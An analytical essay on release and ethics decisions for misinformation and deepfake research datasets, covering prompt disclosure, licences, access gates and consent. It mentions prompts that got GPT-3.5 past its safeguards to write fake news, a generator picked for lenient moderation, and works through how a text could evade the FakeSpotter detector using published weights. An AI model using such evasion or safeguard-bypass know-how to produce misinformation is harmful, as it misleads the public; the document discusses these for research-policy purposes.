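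Researchers need the original prompts to test why personalised prompts led to fewer refusals. The personalised prompts were also longer, and Zugecova and colleagues acknowledge that length might explain the drop. Another team could test this by adding irrelevant text of the same length to the prompts that mentioned no audience. Without the originals, it would have to write its own versions, and a different result would not show that the first study was wrong. A team that obtains the generated articles can still run other checks, such as counting the refusals or testing whether personalisation really reduced the average share of articles that three detectors caught from 90.9% to 87.7%.

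Publishing the prompts does not guarantee an exact replication either. In a trial in March 2023, ChatGPT refused or added a warning for 25 of the 120 texts that Vykopal and colleagues requested. In their final experiment later that year, it did so for only 15. Because companies change their models, the saved texts may be the only lasting evidence of how a model once behaved. Teams therefore have a strong reason to share outputs, whether or not they publish their prompts.

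The prompts that Lucas and colleagues released were at least as sensitive, since they got GPT-3.5 to produce fake news that its safeguards otherwise blocked. But GPT-3.5 runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company could change the model in response. Nobody can update every copy of a downloaded model, and five of the six models in the 2024 study were available to download. The decision to publish a prompt should therefore depend more on whether anyone can fix the weakness than on how alarming the prompt looks. If a company can fix it, the researchers could also warn the company before they publish.

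### Withholding the false texts

Lucas and colleagues left 5,097 human-written false posts and articles out of F3. Of these, 2,650 came from two existing research datasets, CoAID and FakeNewsNet. Leaving them out does little to stop deceivers or hinder other researchers, since both could look for them there. The other 2,447 came from the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes, and another team would have to collect them again.

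Those newly collected items bear on one of the paper's main findings, that language models have more trouble recognising human-written misinformation than machine-written misinformation. This was true of GPT-3.5 for material from before September 2021, when its training data ended, but for later material it scored higher on human-written articles and posts than on any of the machine-written versions. An outside team might want to examine the later human-written fakes to find out why, but they are all in the part that is hardest to replace.

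Two of the F3 researchers, Jason Lucas and Dongwon Lee, also worked on *Lost in Speech*, which follows a similar policy. Aristombayeva and colleagues provide links and labels instead of their source articles and 290 false stories that a Kazakhstani fact-checking organisation had debunked. They want to respect copyright and avoid recirculating fakes. These reasons call for different kinds of review, because a publisher's permission could remove the copyright problem but would not make a false story less misleading.

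Links are less reliable than the text itself, because some of the source pages have already gone offline and publishers can change the others. The Kazakh test would be particularly hard to reconstruct, because 225 of its 290 false stories are Google translations from Russian. The release does not include the translations, and Google Translate might word them differently today. Other researchers therefore can't exactly repeat the test in which the detectors achieved F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.88 on real misinformation. The team could list a hash of each text without republishing the text itself. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if even one letter of the text does, so others could use it to check whether they had recovered the same version.

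Aristombayeva and colleagues argue that their resource does not introduce new misinformation into circulation. That is a fair description of how they handled the 290 old stories, but the release also contains 8,301 machine-written alterations of real news articles. Each is labelled as synthetic, but the label can be removed. New falsehoods that no fact-checker has answered deserve at least as much caution as old ones that have been debunked.

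Some researchers paraphrase real posts instead of withholding them. Spitale and Germani do this for the examples they print, so that readers cannot trace the original posters. A careful paraphrase preserves a factual claim, so it can work well in a dataset for fact-checking. It is less suitable for testing a detector like FakeSpotter, which scores a text on how it is written, because rewording may change the score.

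Kanaan and colleagues had a different reason for caution, because their false notices ask the reader to do something, such as make a payment or disclose a password. A fraudster would have to adapt the notices, which use fictional organisations and links that do not work. Other researchers could generate similar ones with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, as the team did, but the mix of notices strongly affects the results. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on none of the 79 notices about payments and passwords but on 48% of the 117 about schedules, places and procedures, which is 29% overall. With 117 notices of the first type and 79 of the second, the same rates would give 19% overall.

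A team that did not know the original mix could mistake this difference for a failed replication. Kanaan and colleagues reduce the problem by reporting the two groups separately. Access on request should solve most of what remains, if someone still answers requests several years later.

### FakeSpotter as a worked case

FakeSpotter shows how hard it is to explain a detector while keeping part of it secret. GPT-4o mini first scores a text on 19 features, including emotional language and the confusion of correlation with causation. Logistic regression, a standard method, then weights the selected features and combines them into a risk index from 0 to 100. Texts of up to 80 words have a separate formula because misinformation differs between short posts and longer articles.

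Spitale and Germani withhold the reusable prompts, detailed scoring rules, decision thresholds, feature weights and model files because they fear that someone trying to deceive people would use them to revise a text until it passed. But their paper gives the boundaries of all six risk bands and the average weights of the most important features. They also write, in their discussion of the paper's limitations, that the scoring rules are available in a public repository, which contradicts their decision to withhold them.

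A deceiver could plan an evasion using only the published figures. Suppose a short post has a risk index of 80, in the highest band. The index is a probability expressed as a percentage, so the odds that the post is misinformation are 4 to 1. Supporting references have an average weight of −1.093. If the deceiver adds enough of them to raise that feature by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between texts, the odds fall to 4 × e^(−1.093), or about 1.34 to 1. Confusing correlation with causation has a weight of +1.025, so reducing that feature by one standard deviation lowers the odds further, to about 0.48 to 1.

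| Version of the post | Odds of misinformation | Risk index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.00 | 80 | Very likely misinformation |
| With more references | 1.34 | 57 | Uncertain, leaning misinformation |
| Also with less confusion of correlation and causation | 0.48 | 32 | Likely true |

This calculation is rough because it uses average weights from repeated training runs and assumes that the other features stay the same and that GPT-4o mini registers both changes. But it requires none of the withheld files. Withholding them therefore hinders replication more than evasion, since a deceiver only needs to know which changes lower the score, while a researcher trying to reproduce it needs the exact prompt, every weight and the figures that put the features on a common scale.

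Spitale and Germani expect evasion to be partly self-defeating, because a text without manipulative features would be less persuasive and spread less widely. This may be true of emotional language, but it is less convincing for references, since an invented citation could make a false post more believable as well as lower its score. If evasion did make a text unpersuasive, there would be less reason to withhold the details.

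An outside team could still test FakeSpotter without seeing the prompts. It could collect several hundred new texts, label them independently and ask the authors to score them without seeing the labels. This would be a stronger test than the original, which used 153 texts, and would not rely on the authors' own judgement. They labelled most of the original texts themselves and did not measure how well independent labellers would agree.

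Such a test would not show why the detector succeeded or failed. To find out, the team would need the restricted parts, which Spitale and Germani offer to researchers who agree not to use them to develop evasion strategies. Read strictly, that condition could rule out tests against deliberately evasive texts, which Spitale and Germani themselves recommend. Even full disclosure would be useful only for a limited time, because OpenAI can change or retire GPT-4o mini.

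### What makes a release decision well reasoned

Authors should name a threat precisely enough for others to judge it. "Harmful use" is too vague, because almost any artefact could contribute to it. Zugecova and colleagues fear that someone will apply their best prompts to new false stories, so a reader can ask whether existing prompts would work as well. Spitale and Germani describe the threat precisely enough for a reader to see that their own paper discloses some of what a deceiver would need.

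Authors should describe the benefit just as precisely. Shchekotov and colleagues want to help people who train and test systems for detecting face swaps, so approved researchers should be able to get the weights without a long wait. For Huang and McKeown, the benefit is better training data, which the released articles provide only in English. Authors should also say which results outsiders can check with the public material and which require the restricted parts.

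None of the eight teams set a date for reconsidering its decision. Spitale and Germani say they are withholding parts of FakeSpotter "at this stage", but don't say when that stage will end. ALADDIN's staged release has no date or condition for making the weights public. A review date would be most useful for restrictions, because a team can lift them later. It would also have given Huang and McKeown a reason to check whether their generator still offered anything that a chatbot did not.

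The imagined team with its altered news photographs could apply this reasoning to the code that made them. Releasing the code could let people forge photographs in bulk, but it could also help researchers build similar datasets for other countries and newer image models. The team could release the photographs and the detector, including its threshold, and give the code to an outside laboratory to check that it works as the paper describes. After twelve months, or sooner if someone else releases a comparable program, the team would review whether withholding the code still prevented misuse, and publish it if it did not.

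## Do dataset licences and access controls work?

Teams that publish a dataset usually attach a licence, which lets people use the material if they meet certain conditions. Some teams also control access by deciding who may download the files. A licence has little effect on people who ignore it unless somebody enforces it, and access controls can fail as soon as one approved user shares a copy.

### What a licence can do

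Copyright lets the owner of a photograph, article or video stop others from copying and publishing it, with exceptions that vary by country. A licence is a promise not to use that power against people who follow the conditions. If someone breaks them, the owner can sue for infringement or ask a website to remove the copy, even if that person is a stranger who never read the licence.

Some terms, such as those in a signed user agreement, also form a contract, and the team that wrote them can sue a user who breaks them even if it does not own the copyright. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If an approved user posts the files on a forum, the team may have a claim against that user but not against everyone who then downloads them.

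In either case, somebody has to notice the breach, identify the person responsible and decide that enforcement is worth the cost. The common types of terms differ in how much they would help against someone who reposts a fake from a dataset as real news.

| Terms | Main conditions | Would reposting a fake as news break them? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive open licence, such as MIT or CC BY | Keep the credit and the licence notice | Only if the credit or notice is missing |
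| Share-alike licence, such as CC BY-SA | Keep the credit and release adapted versions on the same terms | Only if the credit or the terms are missing |
| Non-commercial licence, such as CC BY-NC | Keep the credit and do not use the material commercially | Only if the credit is missing or the use is commercial |
| Custom research agreement | Whatever the parties agree, often research only and no sharing | Usually |
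| Licence that forbids named uses, such as RAIL | Avoid the listed uses and pass the same bans on to others | Yes, if the list includes misinformation |

The licences whose names begin with CC come from Creative Commons, an organisation that writes standard licences for creative work. Their non-commercial condition restricts commercial use, whether or not that use is harmful. It might allow a propagandist to make fakes with a dataset and post them for free, but it would stop a company from using the same dataset to train a detector that it sells to newsrooms.

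*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) as open-source licences with added bans on uses such as surveillance or generating misinformation. Such bans are hard to word well for this field. A total ban on generating misinformation would also stop a team from making fakes to train a detector. A ban that applies only to people who intend harm would allow that team's work, but the owner would have to prove intent to enforce it.

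Custom agreements can be much more detailed. FakeCatcher's *Deep Fakes Dataset Academic Use License Agreement* requires applicants to name a principal investigator and state why they want the data. They may use the dataset for internal academic work for five years, but may not distribute it or use it to provide services to anyone else. The licensor can end the agreement with five days' notice, after which the user must stop using the dataset. The agreement also allows "permitted Derivatives" without defining them, so it is unclear whether the user would also have to give up a detector trained on the data.

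### Material the team does not own

A team can license only the rights it holds. A photographer, agency or publisher usually owns a news photograph, and adding it to a dataset does not change that. Even if the law lets researchers copy photographs for analysis, it may not let them share the copies publicly. Editing a photograph does not remove the owner's rights, because the altered version usually still contains most of the original.

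Singh and colleagues applied different terms to different parts of T-IMPACT, their dataset of altered news photographs and captions. This approach lets a team share its own code and annotations freely while leaving the source material under its owners' terms. The AI-made changes are harder to license because US copyright protects only work with a human author, so a team may own very little of what an image model added to a picture.

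Social media posts raise the same difficulty. People who post a video generally keep their rights in it and give the platform permission to show it, but that permission doesn't cover a researcher who downloads it. Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of fakes that circulated in 2024, includes many such posts, yet it has a CC BY-SA licence, which normally allows commercial use. Chandra and colleagues tell users to check for themselves that any commercial use would be legal. This is sensible, because the licence can't give away the rights of people who never agreed to it.

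Some datasets carry licences that are not valid. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, which circulated under the permissive MIT licence although its 196,640 books came from a pirate library. The books' authors and publishers had not agreed to this, so anyone who relied on the licence lacked the permission it appeared to grant.

### From face videos to a detector

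Researchers often use FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated face videos, to train and test deepfake detectors. To get it, they fill in a form and receive a download link once they are accepted, according to Niessner Lab's *FaceForensics++*. The terms of use, Technical University of Munich's *FaceForensics, FaceForensics++, and DeepFakes Detection Dataset*, allow only non-commercial research and education. Researchers may share the videos with colleagues who first accept the same terms, and the university can end a researcher's access at any time.

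The FaceForensics++ terms contain no clause on datasets or detectors that researchers make from the videos. The university also does not guarantee that the collection respects other people's rights, which matters because the real videos came from YouTube. Anyone who builds on the dataset therefore has some uncertainty about what they may publish.

In *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) made 20,445 synthetic videos from 1,000 real videos in one collection and 363 in a companion collection. For 10,904 of the synthetic videos, the generators worked only from a written description of the source video. For the other 9,541, they also started from a frame of that video, so the results show real people doing things they never did. The researchers released the whole dataset under CC BY-NC to match the restrictions on their sources.

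Copyright is a weak reason to restrict the videos made from descriptions, because they contain no part of the originals. The user agreement for FaceForensics++ is a better reason, because researchers who download the dataset promise to use it only for non-commercial purposes. Releasing a derived dataset for commercial use might break that promise even if it contains no original frames.

The original footage is much easier to see in RLDF, a dataset that Reddy and Das (2026) made by replacing parts of faces in FaceForensics++ frames. If only the mouth is fake, the rest of the cropped picture comes from the original video, and the dataset also includes unaltered frames. Reddy and Das call their sources "consented public-domain" material. That does not fit the university's terms, which limit sharing, because nobody needs permission to use work in the public domain. Unless the university agreed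 to other arrangements, the limit would seem to apply to the frames in RLDF.

It is less clear how these controls apply to detectors trained on the datasets. Leotta and colleagues trained nine detectors on SynthForensics, but their announced release covers the dataset and code, not the trained weights. Detectors trained directly on FaceForensics++ are available, however. *GenD_DINOv3_L_FF*, from the Hugging Face user Ant-One, lists FaceForensics++ as the training data but shows no licence for the detector. Without a licence, the owner keeps all rights by default, so people can download this detector freely but do not have clear permission to use it.

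By contrast, yermandy offers the weights of a related detector, *GenD_PE_L*, under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Its description includes code for trying the detector on two FaceForensics++ frames, but does not list the training data or mention anyone else's terms. A company that read only this description could not tell whether a restriction on the training data might affect its use of the detector.

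One can reasonably argue that the restriction should not cover the weights, which normally contain no videos. Ant-One's training also adjusted only about 0.03% of the parameters in an existing image model. The university in Munich could reply that training a detector for commercial release is a commercial use of the videos. But its claim would be against the researcher who accepted the terms, and a company that later downloaded the weights would have made no promise to the university.

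### What different gates could stop

Access controls range from a box that anyone can tick to a careful check of each applicant. K-News-Stance-MM, the Korean collection of news articles and images, requires applicants to request access and state their purpose. XPlainVerse, the benchmark of AI-edited images by Narang and colleagues, has a strict user agreement. The table compares both datasets with SynthForensics and Deepfake-Eval-2024.

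| Dataset | How people get access | Whom it could stop | Whom it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthForensics | Accept the terms online, with automatic approval | Companies and researchers who keep their promises | Anyone willing to accept the terms dishonestly |
| K-News-Stance-MM | Send a request with a stated purpose | People without a plausible reason | People who invent a convincing reason |
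| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Show that they work at a research institution or on deepfake detection, until May 2027 | Most anonymous users | Approved users who share their copies |
| XPlainVerse | Accept a strict user agreement | People who fear legal or professional consequences | People who get a copy from someone else |

Leotta and colleagues chose to approve access to the dataset automatically to avoid delaying legitimate researchers. Users promise not to redistribute the dataset and to report any misuse they see, and Hugging Face records that they accepted these terms. Leotta and colleagues can revoke access after documented misuse, but that only prevents further downloads.

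Leotta and colleagues defend this light access control by pointing out that all the generators they used are already public, so an attacker could make similar videos without the dataset. This argument is convincing when it comes to attackers who want new fakes, but less so for the dataset's videos of identifiable people, which anyone could repost as genuine footage. The researchers acknowledge this danger.

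Chandra and colleagues fear that people will use the dataset's real-world fakes to build better generators or learn to evade detectors. Checking applicants' work before granting access should exclude many of these people. From May 2027 anyone who accepts the terms will be able to get the dataset, because newer generators will probably have made its fakes outdated by then. But an old fake of a politician may still mislead voters who have never seen it.

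Asking applicants to state their purpose helps only if someone reads the answers critically, because a fraudster can write "deepfake detection research" as easily as a student can. Reviewers could instead ask for an institutional email address, a supervisor's name and a short explanation of the planned experiment, then check them. These checks would take more time and could exclude freelance journalists or small fact-checking groups, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

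Some teams weaken their access controls by choosing a licence that permits sharing. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is under CC BY-SA, which allows anyone with a copy to pass it on if they give credit and keep the same licence. An approved researcher could therefore publish the whole collection, unless the terms of use separately prohibit this. *FakeAVCeleb* (2021), which presents a dataset of fake videos with matching audio, has the same problem. Its makers screen each request by hand to limit misuse, but release the data under a Creative Commons licence that permits sharing.

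The agreement for SynthForensics forbids redistribution, but the dataset's CC BY-NC licence allows non-commercial sharing. A signatory who shared the dataset would break the agreement with Leotta and colleagues, but people who received the copy could cite the licence as permission to keep and share it. Creative Commons licences can't be revoked for people who follow their terms. A team that wants to control copies would do better with a custom agreement like FakeCatcher's, which gives no general permission to share.

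Even a consistent agreement becomes less reliable as more people get access. Suppose each approved user independently has a 1-in-500 chance of leaking the files. With 50 users, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%. With 1,000 users, it is about 86%. The team could hide small differences in each copy so that it could trace a leak, which might deter some users from leaking.

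Access controls are therefore most useful when there are few users or the danger fades quickly. They can keep a new evasion method from spreading while others update their detectors. They are much less suitable as permanent protection for a dataset that thousands of researchers need.

### How often licence terms survive reuse

*Don't Trust the Label* provides the best evidence on what happens to licences. Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada traced 232,270 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model trained on it, to an application on GitHub. They grouped licences by the kind of obligation imposed and checked whether the application still carried a licence from the dataset's group. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no recognisable licence.

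In the remaining 87,639 chains, permissive licences survived to the application 95.1% of the time. Every group of licences with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for example, survived in only 739 of 15,678 chains. A permissive licence replaced most of the missing terms, so the next user would believe that almost any use was allowed.

Developers often kept licences designed for AI, such as RAIL, when they trained a model on a dataset, but kept only 4.2% of them when they built an application on a model. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a recognisable licence had dropped its terms. A ban on misinformation would be of little use if most people who built on a model dropped it in this way.

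*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by the same group, found licence conflicts in 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications. This rate depends heavily on how one treats AI licences. In 84.9% of the conflicts, an application with a permissive licence included a model with an AI licence. Without those cases, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. When the group applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same links, it found conflict rates of 1.1% and 3.2%.

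They correctly argue that the older rules miss restrictions specific to AI. But an application can have its own permissive licence without breaking the model's, if it passes on the model's terms where required. An application that fetches the model from Hugging Face each time, instead of including a copy, may have even fewer obligations. The 35.5% is therefore better evidence of poor labelling than of how many developers broke the law.

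Both studies have this limitation because they examine labels, not behaviour. A student who drops a non-commercial label from a free application may never use the model commercially, although someone who copies the application might. A company could also keep the label and ignore it. A court might decide that some of a dataset's terms do not extend to a model trained on it, in which case the model's developer had no duty to keep them.

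The 2026 chains may not be typical either. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and Jewitt and colleagues could trace only those. They also concentrated on popular models and datasets. The Wikipedia dataset alone began 4,849 chains, of which 86 kept both of its licence types. The survival rates therefore partly reflect how developers treated a few famous datasets, and might differ for a collection of fake news photographs.

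The high survival rate of permissive licences overstates compliance, because developers often fail to meet the licences' conditions, such as including the licence text and crediting the owner. In a study of permissive labels, Jewitt and colleagues found that 96.5% of datasets lacked the full licence text. Even when a model came with proper notices, only 5.75% of applications preserved them. Since developers neglect conditions that would take a minute to meet, carelessness probably also explains many of the lost restrictions.

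### Copies that outlast the terms

A research licence may achieve little once a model's weights are public, as the face-swapping model inswapper shows. The InsightFace project licensed its model for non-commercial research, but other developers built it into popular face-swapping tools, including Roop, which reached the sexual deepfake forum described earlier. People who install a finished tool may never see the model's licence, and the licence is unlikely to deter those who want to abuse someone.

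Inswapper has also been useful for the research its licence allows. Reddy and Das used it as one of eight face-swapping programs to make RLDF. A detector called Effort had an AUC of 0.98 on images in which inswapper had replaced the whole face, but only 0.80 when only the eyes were fake. Finding this weakness required inswapper's output but not its weights.

Withdrawing a dataset does not remove existing copies. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined about 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of images of people. The creators of two of them, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, had withdrawn their data in 2019, but copies and derived datasets remained online and researchers continued to use them. These researchers published under their own names, so they had more reason to behave responsibly than an anonymous deceiver would. Some may not have known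 about the withdrawal, since a copy on another website need not mention it.

A team that withdraws a dataset can reduce accidental use of it by leaving the original page online with an explanation. It can also write to everyone who received the data, but only if it kept a list of them. Someone who deliberately keeps a copy will ignore the message, but most researchers probably would not want to base a new study on withdrawn data.

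### Has anyone enforced such terms?

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that US courts would enforce many of the restrictions companies place on AI models. They argue that copyright mostly does not cover model weights or outputs, so there may be nothing to license. A company could sue for breach of contract instead, but a court might reject the claim if it would recreate copyright protection through contract. They found that model makers had suspended some accounts but had not sought damages or court orders to enforce their terms.

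They see this as only partly a problem, because the same restrictions can discourage honest research. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit those directly. Such a law would apply to everyone, including people who got an unofficial copy of a model, but it would still be hard to enforce against an anonymous user in another country.

Copyright clearly protects most news photographs, while its protection of models is less clear. But photographers and publishers have the strongest legal claim over a dataset of such photographs, and they may care more about lost sales than about misinformation. The researchers who want to prevent misuse may own only the labels. If someone reposts a fake from their dataset as news, they may have to persuade the photographer to complain.

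Courts have enforced the terms of ordinary software licences. *Don't Trust the Label* cites a 2023 ruling by a court in Milan that a company had lost its permission by not following an open-source licence, so its commercial distribution of the software was infringement. The case involved an owner with clear rights and an identifiable company that was making money, which a complaint about a leaked dataset would often lack.

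Copyright owners can also force a dataset's withdrawal, as the Danish Rights Alliance did on their behalf with Books3 in 2023. In a separate US case, a judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The owners relied on their copyright, not on the dataset's licence, and acted after companies had trained models on the books. These cases are stronger evidence that copyright owners can win takedowns and compensation than that a research team can control how its dataset is later used.

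Licences can still influence people when nobody sues. Leotta and colleagues left fakes made with the video generator HunyuanVideo out of their detection benchmark, SynthForensics, because they understood the generator's licence to prohibit research use and dataset distribution. The licence deterred people who wanted to improve detection, but a deceiver would have much less reason to avoid the generator.

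People's willingness to follow licence terms can also be useful when the restriction is well chosen. Leotta and colleagues carried the non-commercial terms of FaceForensics++ into their own release, and many universities and companies would avoid a dataset whose terms clearly forbade their plans. A licence also gives a website a simple reason to remove an unauthorised copy without deciding whether the copy is dangerous. This benefit is modest, but adding a licence takes the team almost no work.

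Jewitt and colleagues advise owners to add a contract or access controls if they need others to comply with their terms. The imagined team with the altered news photographs would therefore release its own labels under an open licence and the pictures under a custom agreement. Each applicant would name a responsible person and promise not to share the pictures, and the agreement would state whether users may sell detectors trained on them. The team would include the terms in every download and keep a list of recipients, which it would also need if someone in a photograph asked to be removed.

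## What is owed to real people shown in the data?

A list of the dataset's recipients helps a team act on a removal request, but the person asking may never have agreed to be in the data. Most people whose faces and names appear in this research took no part in it. They appear because someone photographed them, reported on them or posted a video of them, and a fake can harm them in ways the original did not.

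Suppose the imagined team alters a news photograph so that a shopkeeper seems to be throwing a brick. If the picture circulates without its label, his customers may believe it, which would damage his reputation. The original photograph also affects his privacy, because it may show where he works and whom he was with, and he has no say in who studies it. A name alone can also cause harm. Aristombayeva and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written news articles may attribute invented statements to real people, who might then have to explain them.

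Voice recordings can be used for fraud. Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026), in *BabelFake*, recorded 496 people in five languages to make a benchmark of fake videos. The collection has about ten minutes of genuine footage per person on average, and one of the voice-cloning programs the team used typically needs only 10 to 30 seconds. If the recordings leaked, strangers would have more than enough audio to clone a participant's voice and use it to phone the participant's relatives.

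A sexual fake violates a person's dignity even if nobody believes it, so labelling it as synthetic does little for the victim. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* also describes victims who withdraw from online life for fear of harassment.

### Do public figures have weaker claims?

There are good reasons to think politicians and celebrities can object to less than private people can. Voters need to discuss what politicians do. A minister also chose a public role and has a press office that can deny a fake. US law reflects part of this reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a guide to the 2025 federal law on intimate images, notes that speech about matters of public concern generally gets more constitutional protection than speech about purely private matters. A labelled picture of a prime minister at a summit she never attended does her little harm if it is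 shared only among researchers.

But a fake of a public figure is also more likely to spread, and a denial may come after the vote. Holding office also doesn't imply consent to sexual images. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women, on eleven websites, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. If such abuse discourages women from standing for office, it harms voters too.

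"Public figure" is also a loose term. On Civitai, for example, users applied the "Celebrity" tag to someone with fewer than 10,000 followers. A public role weakens a person's claim against labelled fakes about their public conduct, but not against sexual fakes, and it does little to justify fakes about their health or children.

The best reason to use real public figures is that detectors have to work on them. A detector developed on webcam recordings may fail on a politician filmed under studio lights. Leotta and colleagues found that the AUC of one detector, GenConViT, fell from 0.84 to 0.66 when they replaced the genuine videos in their test with celebrity footage. The fakes in the second test also matched the genuine videos less closely in content, so the celebrities may not explain the drop. Still, good results on one group of people don't guarantee good results on another.

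In that test, only the genuine footage came from a celebrity collection. A team can therefore measure how often a detector wrongly flags real videos of politicians without making any fake ones. It needs fakes to measure how many the detector misses, but it can often collect ones already in circulation, as Chandra and colleagues did for Deepfake-Eval-2024. Making new fakes of a real politician is easier to justify when those in circulation don't yet use the technique the team wants to test.

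Commercial terms of service can also prevent researchers from training detectors on images of real people. For *MiRAGeNews*, Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of real and AI-generated news images with captions. They wanted to train the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini to detect the fakes, but the terms did not allow training on images with public figures and faces, which ruled out most of the dataset.

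### Where the faces come from

Researchers get faces for their datasets in four main ways, which differ in what the people shown agreed to and what they can do if they object.

| Source of faces | What the people agreed to | What happens if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers record themselves | The uses described in the consent form | The team can find and delete their material |
| Public posts | Usually nothing to do with research | The team can delete the material, but few people know to ask |
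| Existing face collections | Whatever the first team arranged, which may be nothing | Each later dataset needs its own deletion |
| Invented people | Nothing, since the fake is not meant to show anyone real | Someone who resembles a fake may struggle to prove a connection |

For the Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2020, Facebook used recordings of 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to let it alter their likenesses, but many later projects did not ask for consent. Segna and colleagues compare their dataset with three other recent multilingual ones. None of the three had consent from the people shown, and only one had ethics approval.

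The BabelFake consent form explains what the team will record, who may use the recordings and how someone could misuse them. Participants could invent their answers to the recorded questions to avoid revealing anything about their lives. In the form, the team promises to make only "benign deepfake videos", with no misleading, harmful or inappropriate content. The team therefore can't use the same faces in sexual or defamatory fakes without asking the participants again.

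Participants earned £9 an hour for a session of about 40 minutes, or roughly £6. This is reasonable pay for the time, but the risk from releasing a participant's face and voice may last for decades, and someone who needs the money may not think that far ahead. A team could reduce this problem by letting people record first and decide about release a few days later.

Consent also made the research more informative. Because participants stated their own ethnicity, Segna and colleagues could show that a detector called SpeechForensics had an AUC of 0.81 on white participants and 0.75 on others. With scraped videos, they would have had to guess people's ethnicity from their appearance.

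Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *So-Fake*, took about 33,000 genuine images from five social media platforms to test detectors. They did not ask the people shown for consent, because they used only public posts and had no contact with the account holders. They also had no institutional ethics review, reasoning that participants faced little risk because they only labelled and compared images. This reasoning leaves out the people shown in the images, who had the most to lose, and a US ethics board would leave them out too because they were not participants.

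The person shown in a public post may not be the one who posted it. Huang, Li and colleagues discuss a genuine image of a man holding a young girl, which their system wrongly classified as tampered. A young child cannot meaningfully agree to this use of her picture, and a parent who posted it for friends probably did not expect software to label it as tampered.

For So-Fake, reviewers excluded images with sensitive personal information or high privacy risks, and anyone may ask the team to remove an image and all the fakes made from it. For X and Instagram, the team released links instead of the genuine images. It lists this as a limitation because a link stops working if someone deletes the post. That benefits the person shown, but a tampered copy keeps most of the original picture and remains after the post is deleted.

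Reusing existing photo collections makes consent harder to trace. So-Fake's training set includes faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and FFHQ, a collection of photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The Flickr photographers had chosen licences that allow reuse, but a photographer's licence is not permission from the person in the picture. People can search FFHQ by Flickr username and ask for pictures to be removed. This helps photographers find pictures they took, but it doesn't help strangers who appear in them.

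In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston (2025) advises researchers to look for consent problems that a dataset's creators did not mention, and to check whether anyone has withdrawn the dataset. Even properly obtained consent can become outdated. Actors recorded some of the source videos for SynthForensics in 2019 or earlier, for a deepfake detection dataset. An actor who agreed to face-swapping then might not have expected a program to generate a whole performance from one frame.

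Using invented people avoids most of these problems. More than half of the SynthForensics videos were generated from text alone, and the team removed references to identifiable people from that text. A generator can still produce a face that resembles a real person, by chance or because that person appeared in its training data. Invented faces are also of limited use for testing detectors that compare a video with genuine footage of the same person.

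### When someone wants to leave

Segna and colleagues promise that if a participant withdraws from BabelFake, they will delete the person's recordings and every fake that uses their face or voice. On average, each withdrawal would remove about 770 to 1,530 of the 379,582 fakes, depending on how many combine two people. Removing at most 0.4% of a benchmark would hardly change its results, so a team has little scientific reason to resist such a request.

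Copies already distributed are harder to deal with, and the consent form warns that the team may be unable to recall them. Under the access agreement, recipients must delete a person's data when the team tells them to, and the team keeps a record of recipients so that it can contact them. It also numbers each version of the dataset so that later papers can state whether the version they used includes that person's data.

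The promise covers the data but not detectors already trained on it. This is usually acceptable, because a detector doesn't normally reproduce the faces in its training data. A generator trained to imitate a particular person does, so the team should delete the generator as well.

The main obstacle with scraped datasets is that people don't know they are in them. A team could provide a page where people search by account name or the address of the original post. Searching by face would find more people, but the team would have to build a face-recognition system covering people who had never agreed to one. The team should also ask for no more proof of identity than it needs, since a victim of a sexual fake may be reluctant to send a passport to strangers.

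### Keeping the worst fakes out

Leotta and colleagues reviewed SynthForensics before and after generating the videos. Three people checked the 1,363 written scene descriptions and flagged 70 for errors or sensitive content. A language model then flagged another 38 that mentioned subjects such as weapons, children or identifiable people, and annotators rewrote them all. Five people later inspected each finished video without knowing which program had made it. They looked for nudity, sexual or violent imagery, recognisable real people and visual faults, and rejected a video if any one of them objected.

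The second stage was necessary because generators sometimes add things nobody asked for. But the rule against recognisable people could not fully apply to the 9,541 videos that started from a frame of real footage, because reviewers also had to reject any that no longer looked like the person in the frame. The review could keep that person out of violent scenes, but their likeness would still be in the dataset.

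Screening also made the benchmark less like real misinformation. The language model's instructions listed "president", "refugee" and "Europe" among the terms to flag, and such subjects are common in political fakes. A team that studies news may need to keep these subjects and screen mainly for what a fake shows a particular person doing.

For T-IMPACT, the dataset of altered news pictures and captions, Singh and colleagues excluded flagged sensitive cases from the release, and their packaging process produces a quarantine file. Quarantining an item, unlike deleting it, lets a second reviewer correct a mistaken exclusion. But it can leave the most harmful material in one place, so the team needs to limit who can open the file and decide when to delete it. The team should also publish its exclusion criteria and the number of cases excluded, so that others can judge what the dataset lacks.

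Huang, Dugan and colleagues were less cautious. They asked GPT-4 for "fictional captions that could be considered harmful or misleading" and told it to keep every name from the original. They then made the pictures with Midjourney, which they chose partly for its "relatively lenient moderation". Other generators had stricter rules against graphic crime scenes and invented events involving public figures.

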